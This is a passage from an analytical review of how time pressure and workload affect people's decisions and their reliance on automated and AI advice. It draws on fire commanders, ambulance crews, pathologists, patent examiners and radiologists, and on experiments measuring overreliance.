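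The forest study addresses some of these concerns. Two people who independently coded a sample of 18 decisions agreed on 94% of the codes for how the officer chose an action, and on whether the officer had recognised the situation in 89% of cases. Officers interviewed at the fire reported instantly recognising the situation and acting automatically at 38% of decision points, compared with 23% in interviews months later. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that fading memory makes officers appear to have relied on recognition when they hadn't. The interviewers at the fire also began by pressing officers for comparisons between options, and accepted another account only when officers gave none. They had asked for hard incidents, which should have brought out more deliberation than routine ones.

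The objection that hardly anyone scored the results is harder to answer. Klein and colleagues studied how the commanders decided, not whether they were right, and some of the incidents included errors. Klein concedes that where a task has no correct answer, his field treats the experts' own strategies as the standard. Research that uses this standard cannot show that the experts are systematically wrong. The samples also consisted of people who had risen to command, so they left out anyone whose quick judgements had ended their career.

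Defenders of the approach reply that the alternative may be worse when time is short. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Zakay and Wooler (1984), who trained people to compare options systematically. The training improved their decisions when they had enough time but made no difference when they were rushed. There is also some evidence from chess, where researchers can grade each move. When Klein and others asked skilled players to think aloud, the first moves they thought of were much better than random legal moves. This supports the claim that an expert's first idea is usually workable, at least in a game with fixed rules and no missing information.

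Daniel Kahneman, whose experiments had made him suspicious of expert intuition, worked with Klein to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough for the cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A person's confidence isn't evidence that the judgement is sound, because people feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

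Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. In one of the fireground incidents, a commander knew that if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. When it did not, he concluded that the fire was further inside. A firefighter gets thousands of lessons like that. Air defence meets the conditions less well, because real attacks are rare, pilots' intentions are invisible, and an officer who treats a harmless aircraft as suspicious may never discover the mistake. The finding that Aegis officers relied on recognition for 95% of their options is therefore weak evidence of how far anyone should rely on those officers' judgement.

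Kahneman and Klein also warned that a professional may have good intuition for one part of a job and poor intuition for another. They added that simple statistical rules tend to beat people where cues predict outcomes only weakly, because rules apply those cues consistently. The case for giving an aid more autonomy under time pressure is thus strongest for judgements on which experts get little feedback, provided someone has tested the aid on the same kind of case. An aid trained on unreliable outcome records has also learned from poor feedback.

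### Ambulance crews and AI

Ambulance crews get more dependable feedback on some parts of a case than on others. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians in the summer of 2025 about their work and their hopes and fears for AI. The clinicians had between one and 35 years of experience. A crew sees within minutes whether a patient breathes more easily after treatment. Feedback on the rest of the case is less dependable because the hospital takes over the patient and, according to the interviewees, only some crews discuss a call afterwards.

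Nine of the 25 interviewees talked about how they perform under stress, and several said that they fall to the level of their training instead of rising to the occasion. Hou and colleagues take this as the same mechanism that Klein found in fire commanders, but the comparison is doubtful. One of the clinicians they quote in support of it warned that people who go on instinct make mistakes, and preferred to follow protocol. A protocol is a written rule for what to do next, whereas Klein and colleagues looked for simple rules that a complete beginner could have followed safely at a fire and found none. Twelve of the interviewees were basic-level technicians with about two and a half years' experience on average. They may rely on protocols because they have not yet seen enough cases to recognise them.

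Protocols hold up well under pressure. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well, remembered the case less well and performed worse overall. Interviewees described tunnel vision, in which they concentrate on the urgent treatment and miss everything else.

They asked for AI that would fill these gaps, for example by tracking protocol steps, checking drug doses, recording when each treatment was given and helping to read heart traces. They rarely wanted AI during the first moments with a patient. Nineteen worried about inaccurate or invented output, and nine worried about over-reliance and loss of skill, especially among newer colleagues.

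They had reason to be wary of an aid that bases its advice on the emergency call. Nineteen said that information from callers and dispatchers often arrives distorted, and one had several times gone to treat reported abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. Crews have learned to check for themselves on arrival. An aid that turned the dispatcher's notes into a recommended treatment would make the same distorted information look more authoritative.

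Hou and colleagues propose that AI should adjust to the urgency of the call. It would make suggestions on minor calls, help on request in more serious ones, and only collect data silently in a cardiac arrest or major injury. But they also recommend alerts for things that a crew with tunnel vision may have overlooked, and those would be most useful in the calls where the aid is meant to be silent. The interviews can't show whether silence or alerts would be better, because the clinicians were discussing AI that most of them had never used in an emergency, and in the part about possible uses the researchers had asked them to imagine that it was always right.

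### Diagnosis or action

Klein and colleagues predicted in 1988 that under time pressure, aids offering options would go unused or make decisions worse, while aids that helped people understand the situation would improve them. The second prediction has held up reasonably well, since most of the naval decisions were about the situation and the Navy's displays helped teams spot important aircraft sooner. The first was partly wrong, because experts do use the options an aid offers, perhaps too readily.

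In *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, St. John (1998) showed 16 naval officers printed pictures of air defence situations for up to 15 seconds each. Every picture included a list of possible responses, which the officers were free to ignore. The list was either complete, ranging from watching the aircraft to preparing to attack it, or shortened to suit the type of aircraft. For a probable airliner, the shortened list included only the mildest responses.

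With the short list, officers gave milder orders towards probable airliners, although their ratings of how threatening the aircraft were did not change. The list affected officers who had served in command or as tactical action officers just as much as less experienced ones. It made no reliable difference for probable enemy aircraft, although it had in an earlier experiment.

A third version showed the full list with the recommended responses in colour, and officers responded much as they did to the plain full list. Leaving options out seems to have influenced officers more than highlighting the recommended ones. The shorter list moved them towards restraint, but a list that left out the mild responses could do the opposite. A designer who shortens a list to save a busy officer's time is therefore making part of the decision.

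In the recognition-primed model, experts act on the first option that seems workable. If the aid displays an action before they have sized up the situation, its suggestion replaces the one they would have thought of. They can still imagine how it would go and reject it, but with seconds left that is the step they are most likely to skip. The same suggestion does less harm once they have formed their own view, and it can be valuable when they have run out of ideas. For example, a prompt that said "rope" could have helped the commander on the overpass.

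An aid's diagnosis can also pre-empt an expert's judgment. Once experts have identified a situation, they have very nearly chosen what to do, so an aid that labels an aircraft hostile or a patient septic comes close to recommending a response, even if its formal role is only analysis. That favours aids that make the evidence easy to see, such as whether an aircraft has been climbing or descending over the past few minutes, and leave the judgment to people with the experience to make it. For experienced people, proposed actions work better as reminders of steps and doses than as a first answer.

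Taynor and colleagues recount a 1987 study in which less experienced fire commanders deliberated over options more than veterans did. A novice therefore has more to gain from a ready answer, and may well make better decisions on average with a good aid. But when the answer is wrong, the novice has little basis for noticing. The officer in the burning house escaped because he knew how the fire should have responded to water, and someone who had never learned this would not have been surprised. Novices may also be unable to recognize the cue itself. A veteran can feel that a roof has gone spongy because fire is burning beneath it, but to inexperienced firefighters every roof can feel spongy.

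An aid could give novices a little of what they lack by pairing each recommendation with a sign that would show it to be wrong. For example, "spray here" would become "spray here, and if the smoke hasn't whitened in a minute, the fire is somewhere else". Novices could then check the advice against what happens, though only in emergencies that leave a minute to look.

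## What deadlines do to people's use of automated advice

Deadlines usually make people worse at using automated advice, but they do not always make people follow it more. Researchers test this by giving people a task, an imperfect aid and too little time. The accumulation model predicts that hurried people will catch fewer of the aid's errors, and they did in most of the experiments that measured this. Some people also followed less of the good advice.

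Lower accuracy doesn't settle whether the person was worth having. For that, the comparison is with the aid working alone. Suppose the aid is right with probability *p*, and the person catches a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overrules a share *s* of its right answers. The pair does better than the aid only if

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *s*

If an aid is right half the time, reviewing its advice improves accuracy when the share of its errors that people catch (*c*) is larger than the share of its right answers that they wrongly change (*s*). If the aid is right 90% of the time, *c* has to be more than nine times *s*, because there are nine right answers for every error.

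### Searching images against the clock

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended on the aid more. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. They suggested that time pressure might be a way to stop people from ignoring good aids.

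Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe earlier work in which time pressure seemed to improve people's use of a highly reliable aid. People with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less with easy targets, because people can find those themselves and have less to gain by deferring to the aid.

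Rieger and Manzey got a less encouraging result in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Their participants looked for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. They inspected the image by moving the mouse over it, which let the researchers measure how much they searched. Time pressure made participants worse at telling whether a target was present when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. With the aid, they also searched less, and less still when hurried. At both levels of time pressure, participants with the aid did worse than the aid alone.

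The same two psychologists had earlier tested people on X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each one. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In one experiment, the advice came before the person's own inspection, and time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid. In the other, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure lowered performance only for people without an aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone would have.

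Rieger and Manzey's participants did worse than the highly reliable aid advising them, though they would have matched it by accepting all its advice. They must therefore have overruled good advice too often for the errors they caught to make up the difference. In the search task, they did this after looking at less of the image. A hurried person can check less without deferring less to the aid.

### Advice before or after a first answer

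*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test of when to show advice. Online participants played doctors treating a series of sick aliens. For each alien, they saw its symptoms and a set of rules, and had to work out which medicine to prescribe. Two medicines would work, but the better one earned a full point and the other earned half a point.

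The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 0.70 on its own. It gave a reason for each recommendation, which participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got no advice, and a fourth got a random mixture of all three arrangements.

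Two timers created the time pressure. One counted down the session, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle timer turned red at zero and kept running into negative numbers, but participants could still answer.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timed and untimed. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted. When advice came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the lack of a clear difference may be that the effects of time pressure lasted. People who began without timers became faster in their first timed shift and stayed fast when the timers were removed, so their later untimed shifts were no longer a fair comparison.

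The second experiment avoided this by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either timed or untimed. When the advice came first, overreliance was 41% without timers and 59% with them, and this time the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. When the advice came second, overreliance was 36% without timers and 44% with them. The AI fell short of the best answer on 40% of puzzles, so the 18-point rise with advice first means that people copied about seven more of its mistakes per hundred puzzles.

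In half of those mistakes, the AI suggested a medicine that worked but was not the best. Participants who checked only that the suggested medicine would work were acting roughly like the fire commanders, who took the first workable action. That might be the right policy in a real emergency.

The aid also became more valuable under time pressure, even as people came to rely on it too much. Timers cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 for people without advice, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 for people shown advice first. With timers, people shown advice second scored slightly higher, at 0.76, but took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At those averages, a 20-minute session would yield about 22 points with advice first and 17 with advice second.

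All the aided groups in the second experiment scored above the AI's 0.70 on average. But when Swaroop and colleagues split people by how much they overrelied on the AI, only the half with less overreliance reliably beat both the AI and unaided people under time pressure. That result is partly built into the split, because copying wrong answers lowers a person's score. However, overreliance in the first ten minutes predicted overreliance in the second ten, and people who relied less on the AI early on still beat it later. Personality questionnaires predicted very little.

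People who differ this consistently may need advice at different moments. In an exploratory analysis of the group with mixed arrangements, overreliers under time pressure scored 55% on hard puzzles when advice came first and 70% when it came second. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. An aid might track how someone uses its advice for ten minutes and then choose the order, but none of these experiments tested such an aid.

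When people answer before seeing an AI's advice, they can have too little time to form their first answer or to weigh the advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately in tasks involving spatial reasoning and estimating counts. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. The time after the advice had a clearer effect. People generally tended to keep their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it.

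These results are consistent with each other if hurried people keep whatever answer they already have. That answer is likely to be the aid's if the advice comes first, and is their own if they answer before seeing it. The order of advice would then matter in much the same way as the choice between management by consent and management by exception, because both determine which answer stands if the person does nothing more.

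Showing advice second therefore doesn't necessarily help people judge it better. It may make them reject more of it, both good and bad. *Who Goes First?* (2022) is one of the few studies to compare the two orders in medicine. People identifying findings on X-rays saw the AI's output either from the start or after recording their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues cite it when warning that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to the advice. They also note that the order made no difference to the time people spent, so the delay seen in the alien puzzles may not occur everywhere.

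### Pathologists and officers

Most of these participants were new to their task, whereas pathologists, who examine tissue for disease, have had years to learn theirs. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Participants judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

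The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Without it, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points, rising to 15.3 with the countdown. With it, their average error was 11.7 points, rising to 12.2 with the countdown. The AI seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

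Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25% tumour content, the level one kind of DNA test requires, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make the error more frequent, as it occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without pressure.

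The AI moved experts from the wrong side of the cutoff that could affect treatment to the right side only 29 times, and it moved them the other way more often. Its advice still brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. Average error can hide the harmful changes, because moving an estimate from 70% to 60% may reduce the average error without changing anything for the patient.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure made automation bias more severe. The final estimates were wrong by an average of 28 points in the 19 cases with the countdown and 19 points in the 19 cases without it. The researchers did not test this difference statistically. Estimates varied widely within each group, and by a rough calculation the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

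The evidence on reliance is somewhat better. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant change. A companion paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports 0.49 and 0.55. It also covers 560 estimates split equally between the two conditions, so it appears to be another analysis of the same data, not independent confirmation.

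The scale is weak here because it ignores whether an expert moved toward the AI's figure or away from it. It divides the distance the expert moved from the first estimate by that distance plus the distance left to the AI's figure. An expert who first estimated 40%, then saw the AI suggest 60% and answered 30% would score 0.25 for reliance despite having moved away from the advice. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent from one occasion to the next, which could raise the score even if experts gave the advice no more weight. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a second model that accounts for direction, and the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. That supports their conclusion, but noise in the hurried first estimates could inflate this figure too.

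A reliance score of 0.54 may be reasonable, since it makes sense to give two estimates equal weight if they are independent and about equally good. The experts also distinguished between good and bad advice, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident in their aided answers relied on it more.

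*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) studied military personnel under shorter time limits. The 36 cadets and officers, whose average age was 26, played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others, and in the rest it would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure. In half the conditions, participants saw an AI recommendation after reviewing the scenario.

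In a study by Salatino and colleagues, participants chose to attack in 96% of the scenarios that clearly favored attacking, 2% of those that clearly favored holding back, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The paper reports only one influence on these rates, the type of scenario. Time pressure and AI both reduced how responsible participants felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 when participants had 15 seconds to decide to 71 when they had 4. The fall under time pressure was larger in the morally difficult scenarios.

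The drop in responsibility is weak evidence that pressure leads to overreliance, although Salatino and colleagues interpret it as support. They don't report how often the AI was right or how often participants agreed with it, and people can feel less responsible for a decision without deciding differently. The difficult scenarios also had no correct answer against which to judge the AI's recommendations.

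### Explanations for people in a hurry

If hurried people can't evaluate advice, a clearer aid might help them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission in a series by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice. Participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to decide. More transparent versions of the aid showed more of the information behind its advice.

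Transparency made people more accurate in accepting and rejecting advice, and they trusted the aid more. Shortening the time limit by 13 seconds made them less accurate and increased their workload, and transparency did not reduce this harm. A designer could still be right to add transparency, since people did better with it, but should not expect it to make up for the lost time, because people also have to read the extra information.

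Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested explanations by asking 302 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which unaided people are only about 55% accurate. Each participant gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw the influential words highlighted, and a third also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers chose the 24 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them.

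In the timed condition, participants earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds in the other conditions. The limit allowed as much time as participants normally took on average, but seeing a timer still made them hurry.

Time pressure lowered accuracy. With both kinds of explanation, people under pressure were less likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. The statistical models confirmed the drop in accuracy but did not establish either change in reliance on its own. If those changes are real, pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad rather than more inclined to follow advice in general.

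The ChatGPT explanations slightly improved accuracy even though they had nothing to do with how the AI had reached its verdict. Haduong and Smith asked ChatGPT to justify the verdict afterwards, and it could have justified the opposite one just as well. A hurried reader who reads such an explanation still can't use it to check the AI's reasoning.

### A chatbot and trick questions

In all these experiments, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it, but chatbot users have to ask for it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer as one's own without checking it. They gave people seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong and let them consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer on some puzzles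 and the obvious wrong one on others, at random.

One of the three experiments tested time pressure. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. Everyone also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, which 47% of participants with no time limit got right, compared with 33% of those with the 30-second limit.

Shaw and Nave found no sign that time pressure made people use the chatbot more. Participants opened it on 54% of puzzles without a time limit and 50% with one. When they had opened it, they followed 75% of its wrong answers without the limit and 72% with it. For right answers, the share fell from 80% to 67%, but this drop was not statistically different from the drop for wrong answers. Timeouts may explain some of it, since the researchers counted them as errors.

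Overreliance was high even without the deadline, and the deadline did not raise it. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, accuracy without the deadline was 80% when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. With the deadline, accuracy was 71% and 12%. The chatbot was right about half the time, so these people averaged about 50% without the deadline and 42% with it. Chatbot users with a deadline did better than people working alone with one, who averaged 33%, but worse than if they had copied the chatbot every time.

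Shaw and Nave conclude that using AI can buffer people against time pressure, but the evidence is mixed. People who rarely or never opened the chatbot lost 17.5 points of accuracy under pressure, about twice as much as users did. But people chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Across both groups, pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points when the chatbot was right, the same as on puzzles without it.

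The choice of puzzles also makes surrender hard to isolate. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people tend to think of first. A participant who typed it in might have accepted the chatbot's answer, or might have already thought of it and then seen the chatbot give the same one. A fairer test would use a wrong answer that no one would have thought of on their own.

Motivation made more difference than time. In another experiment, 450 people worked with no time limit. Some earned money for right answers and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20%. Triage nurses seldom get such immediate feedback.

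### The experiments side by side

The table compares the results. "Pair" means the person working with the aid.

| Experiment | Task | Time allowed | How good the aid was | Effect of pressure | Did the pair beat the aid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Drone target detection | Less or more | High or low reliability | More dependence: good with a reliable aid, bad with an unreliable one | Matched or beat a reliable aid under pressure in related work |
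| Rieger and Manzey, earlier work | Luggage X-rays | 4.5 or 9 seconds | High or low reliability | Harm to aided people only when advice came first | Mostly no |
| Rieger and Manzey, later work | Letters in a simulated medical image | Less or more | Highly reliable | Less searching, no loss of accuracy with the aid | No |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Alien puzzles, 316 people | Untimed, or a 60-second timer without a cut-off | Scored 0.70 | Overreliance up from 41% to 59% with advice first | On average yes, but reliably only for those who overrelied less |
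| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning, counting | Varied before and after advice | Imperfect | Less following when time after the advice was short | Unclear |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Assigning uninhabited vehicles | 12 or 25 seconds | Imperfect | Less accurate use of advice, with or without transparency | Unclear |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Tumour cell estimates, 28 experts | Untimed or 10 seconds | Very accurate on about half the images | Reliance up from 0.48 to 0.54, automation bias 7% in both | Unclear |
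| Haduong and Smith | Fake hotel reviews, 302 people | Untimed, or 30 seconds for a bonus | Right on half the reviews | Lower accuracy, apparently worse at telling good advice from bad | Unclear |
| Shaw and Nave | Trick puzzles, 485 people | Untimed or 30 seconds | Right about half the time | Lower accuracy, no rise in following wrong advice | Frequent users tied without the limit and lost with it |
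| Salatino and colleagues | Drone attacks, 36 cadets and officers | 4 or 15 seconds | Not reported | No reported effect on attacks, less sense of responsibility | Unclear |

### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement is about words. Rosbach and colleagues cite the luggage study as evidence that people rely less on aids when time is short. Salatino and colleagues cite it as a warning about overreliance, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions can be true, since reliance covers all the advice people accept and overreliance covers only the wrong advice they accept.

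Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. An unhurried person accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. A hurried person accepts 64 right ones and 12 wrong ones. Reliance, the share of all recommendations accepted, falls from 84% to 76%, while overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, rises from 40% to 60%. A researcher who measured only one of these rates would miss the change in the other.

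The aid's accuracy then determines whether more reliance is good or bad. Rice and colleagues found that the same tendency helped with one aid and hurt with another. When the AI is wrong half the time, as in the hotel-review and trick-puzzle experiments, people have many chances to be misled, and deference looks foolish. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the same deference would produce few errors. A person reviewing its answers would improve accuracy only if the share of wrong answers they corrected were more than 19 times the share of right answers they spoiled.

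The experiments also differed in how much effort it took to check the advice. In a search task, checking whether the aid has missed something means doing the search again, so a person with 4.5 seconds for a bag has no quicker way to verify the advice. In the alien puzzles, participants could quickly confirm that a medicine worked, but to confirm that it was the best one they had to go through the other rules. This difference in effort may explain why people accepted so many second-best answers.

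The length of a time limit is a poor measure of how much pressure it creates. People without advice took 86 seconds over an alien puzzle when they had no timer, so a 60-second limit put them under real pressure. A 30-second limit for a hotel review was about as long as people took anyway. Pathologists normally judge tumour content by a brief look because counting the cells takes too long, and a ten-second limit reduced their accuracy by less than two points. People who can do most of the task alone in the time available can compare their own answer with the aid's, but others have to choose between the aid's answer and a guess. Following the aid may then be their best decision, even if it looks like bias in the results.

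Experimenters who switch the same person between timed and untimed work may underestimate the effect of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues found a clear rise in overreliance only after they stopped switching people between the two. If skipping checks becomes a lasting habit in real jobs, staff may keep doing it after a rushed period ends. But the evidence for a lasting habit covers about twenty minutes of work, and a night's sleep might break it.

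### People, stakes and systems still untested

Few of the participants were experts. The pathologists were the main exception, but they did the task through a website, without the patient's history. Most of the officers and cadets were probably too young to have made many such decisions in real situations. No experiment tested triage nurses, air traffic controllers or fire commanders on their own work with an aid and a tight time limit. Experience might protect them, as it seemed to protect the pathologists, or it might make them more confident when they hurriedly correct an aid that has become better than they are.

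The stakes were also small. The best participant in each group of alien doctors won three dollars, and no real patients were at risk. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw called the puzzles "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" and said studies in medicine, law and education should come next. Real danger might make people check more carefully, but it would also add fear, noise and other people's demands, which the experiments left out.

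None of these experiments used an AI system close to the best of late 2026. Researchers mostly fixed the aid's accuracy in advance, used a simple classifier or, in Shaw and Nave's case, told an older chatbot when to be wrong. Measuring the effects of errors this way requires errors to be common, but someone working with a much better aid might go weeks without seeing one. Twenty minutes with an AI that often fails can't show whether that person would still be checking when an error came, or how many good answers they would have changed for the worse before then.

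The experiments also kept autonomy almost constant, with the aid advising and the person having to give the answer. When time ran out, the researchers usually recorded a late or missing answer and moved on to the next case. A hospital or a warship can't do that, because a missing answer still has consequences for the patient or the aircraft. Researchers could compare consent and veto directly by keeping the task, the aid and the time limit the same and changing only what happens when the person hasn't answered in time. In one group nothing would happen, and in the other the aid's recommendation would be carried out.

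## What happens to checking when cases arrive faster

Most experiments on deadlines give people one case at a time, so a slow answer doesn't delay any others. People who review an aid's output at work usually have a queue, so every extra minute on one case delays all the cases behind it. Waits become long well before the reviewer has more work than they have time to do.

### A queue near its limit

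Suppose a reviewer can check 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes on average. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random, one person handles them in order, and checking times vary widely around their average. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the average time from a case's arrival to its clearance is

1 / (μ − λ) hours

When 10 cases arrive per hour, each takes 30 minutes to clear on average, with 25 minutes of waiting and five of checking. When 11.5 arrive, the average is two hours. A 15% rise in arrivals has quadrupled the delay, even though the reviewer is still keeping up. Above 12 an hour, cases arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, so the backlog grows without limit and there is no stable average. At 15 an hour, it grows by about 24 cases in an eight-hour shift.

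The waits are long because cases arrive in clusters, and the reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to check cases that haven't come yet. At 10 cases an hour, the reviewer is busy 83% of the time and has enough slack to clear a cluster fairly soon. At 11.5 an hour, the reviewer is busy 96% of the time, and the next cluster often arrives before the last one is cleared. Steadier arrivals would shorten the waits, but delays would still climb steeply near the reviewer's limit.

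When cases arrive faster than a reviewer can check them fully, the reviewer has to let work pile up, shorten the checks or skip some of them. Reviewers are more likely to shorten or skip checks when cases can't wait.

### What shorter checks let through

Lijo's curve for the search for errors gives a rough estimate of how many more errors reviewers miss when they have less time per case. This example assumes that a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a case catches a share 1 − e^(−*t*/3) of the aid's errors, and that the aid errs in 5% of cases. Neither figure was measured.

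| Cases per hour | Checking | Errors caught | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Five minutes each | 81% | 0.09 |
| 60 | One minute each | 28% | 2.1 |
| 60 | Five minutes for 12 cases, none for the other 48 | 16% | 2.5 |
| 60 | None | 0% | 3.0 |

When a reviewer goes from ten careful checks an hour to sixty quick ones, missed errors rise about 23-fold, because the aid makes six times as many errors and each one is 3.8 times as likely to get through. The reviewer also works harder, checking for all 60 minutes of the hour instead of 50.

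On this curve, a quick look at every case misses slightly fewer errors than a proper look at a fifth of them. But if the reviewer needs the first minute just to understand the case, the quick looks catch nothing and the few proper ones do better.

### Less time for each case

The American patent office provides a good test of shorter checks, because it cuts examiners' time while leaving them the same kind of work. An examiner's hours per application depend on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by 10 to 15%. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners don't simply get easier ones.

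*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) covers decisions by about 9,000 examiners on more than a million applications. As examiners' time per application roughly halved, the share they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, against an overall average of 68%. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and less often rejected applications as obvious, the objection that takes longest to establish.

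Lack of time pushes examiners toward granting patents because the law presumes that an application is sound. An examiner who can't explain in time why it should fail has to grant it. This resembles management by exception. Under the opposite presumption, hurried examiners might reject good inventions instead.

The additional patents appear to be weaker. The European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application, accepted a smaller share of the inventions that American examiners approved after a promotion. Promotion to the highest grades also frees examiners from needing a colleague's signature, which could explain part of the change. But grant rates also rose after lower promotions, which didn't change the signature requirement. Growing experience is an unlikely cause, because grant rates tended to fall as examiners spent more years in one grade.

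A later study of drug patents gives more reason to think the lost time is responsible. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) examined patents on secondary features of a drug, such as how a patient takes it. After a single promotion, the share of an examiner's approvals that the European office also accepted fell by about 10 percentage points. They found no such fall for patents on active ingredients, where the search is simpler. In 2010 the American office gave every examiner two more hours per application, and the signs of validity for secondary patents improved. Because examiners got this extra time without a change in rank, the improvement helps separate the effect of time from that of promotion.

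In a small experiment, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at the faster speed. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports Muroff and Berlin's warning that much of the research on reading speed uses too few radiologists and images to support general claims.

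Records of ordinary work don't show the same pattern. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT scans with a reporting discrepancy took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 for scans without one. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes research that linked errors to longer reading times and to busier shifts. But a difficult scan takes longer to read and is easier to get wrong, so we can't tell from these records what would happen if a hospital made radiologists read the same scan faster.

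The number of scans in a shift is a better measure here, since radiologists don't set it scan by scan. In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted 643 errors by specialists in brain and spine imaging at an American teaching hospital over seven years. The error rate was 1.34 per thousand scans in shifts of up to 19 scans and 3.03 in shifts of 67 to 90. The second rate is 2.26 times the first, not "226% higher" as the paper states. At those rates, a shift of 80 scans would have 4.2 times as many scans as a shift of 19 but about 9.5 times as many errors.

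The true gap between quiet and busy shifts could be smaller or larger. Ivanovic and colleagues chose the boundaries between groups by looking for the sharpest statistical divisions, which tends to exaggerate differences. But they also suggest that busy shifts may contain more simple scans, which would hide some of the harm. They did not adjust for shift length, so a radiologist with 80 scans may have been more tired as well as more rushed.

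### A busy day and a busy week

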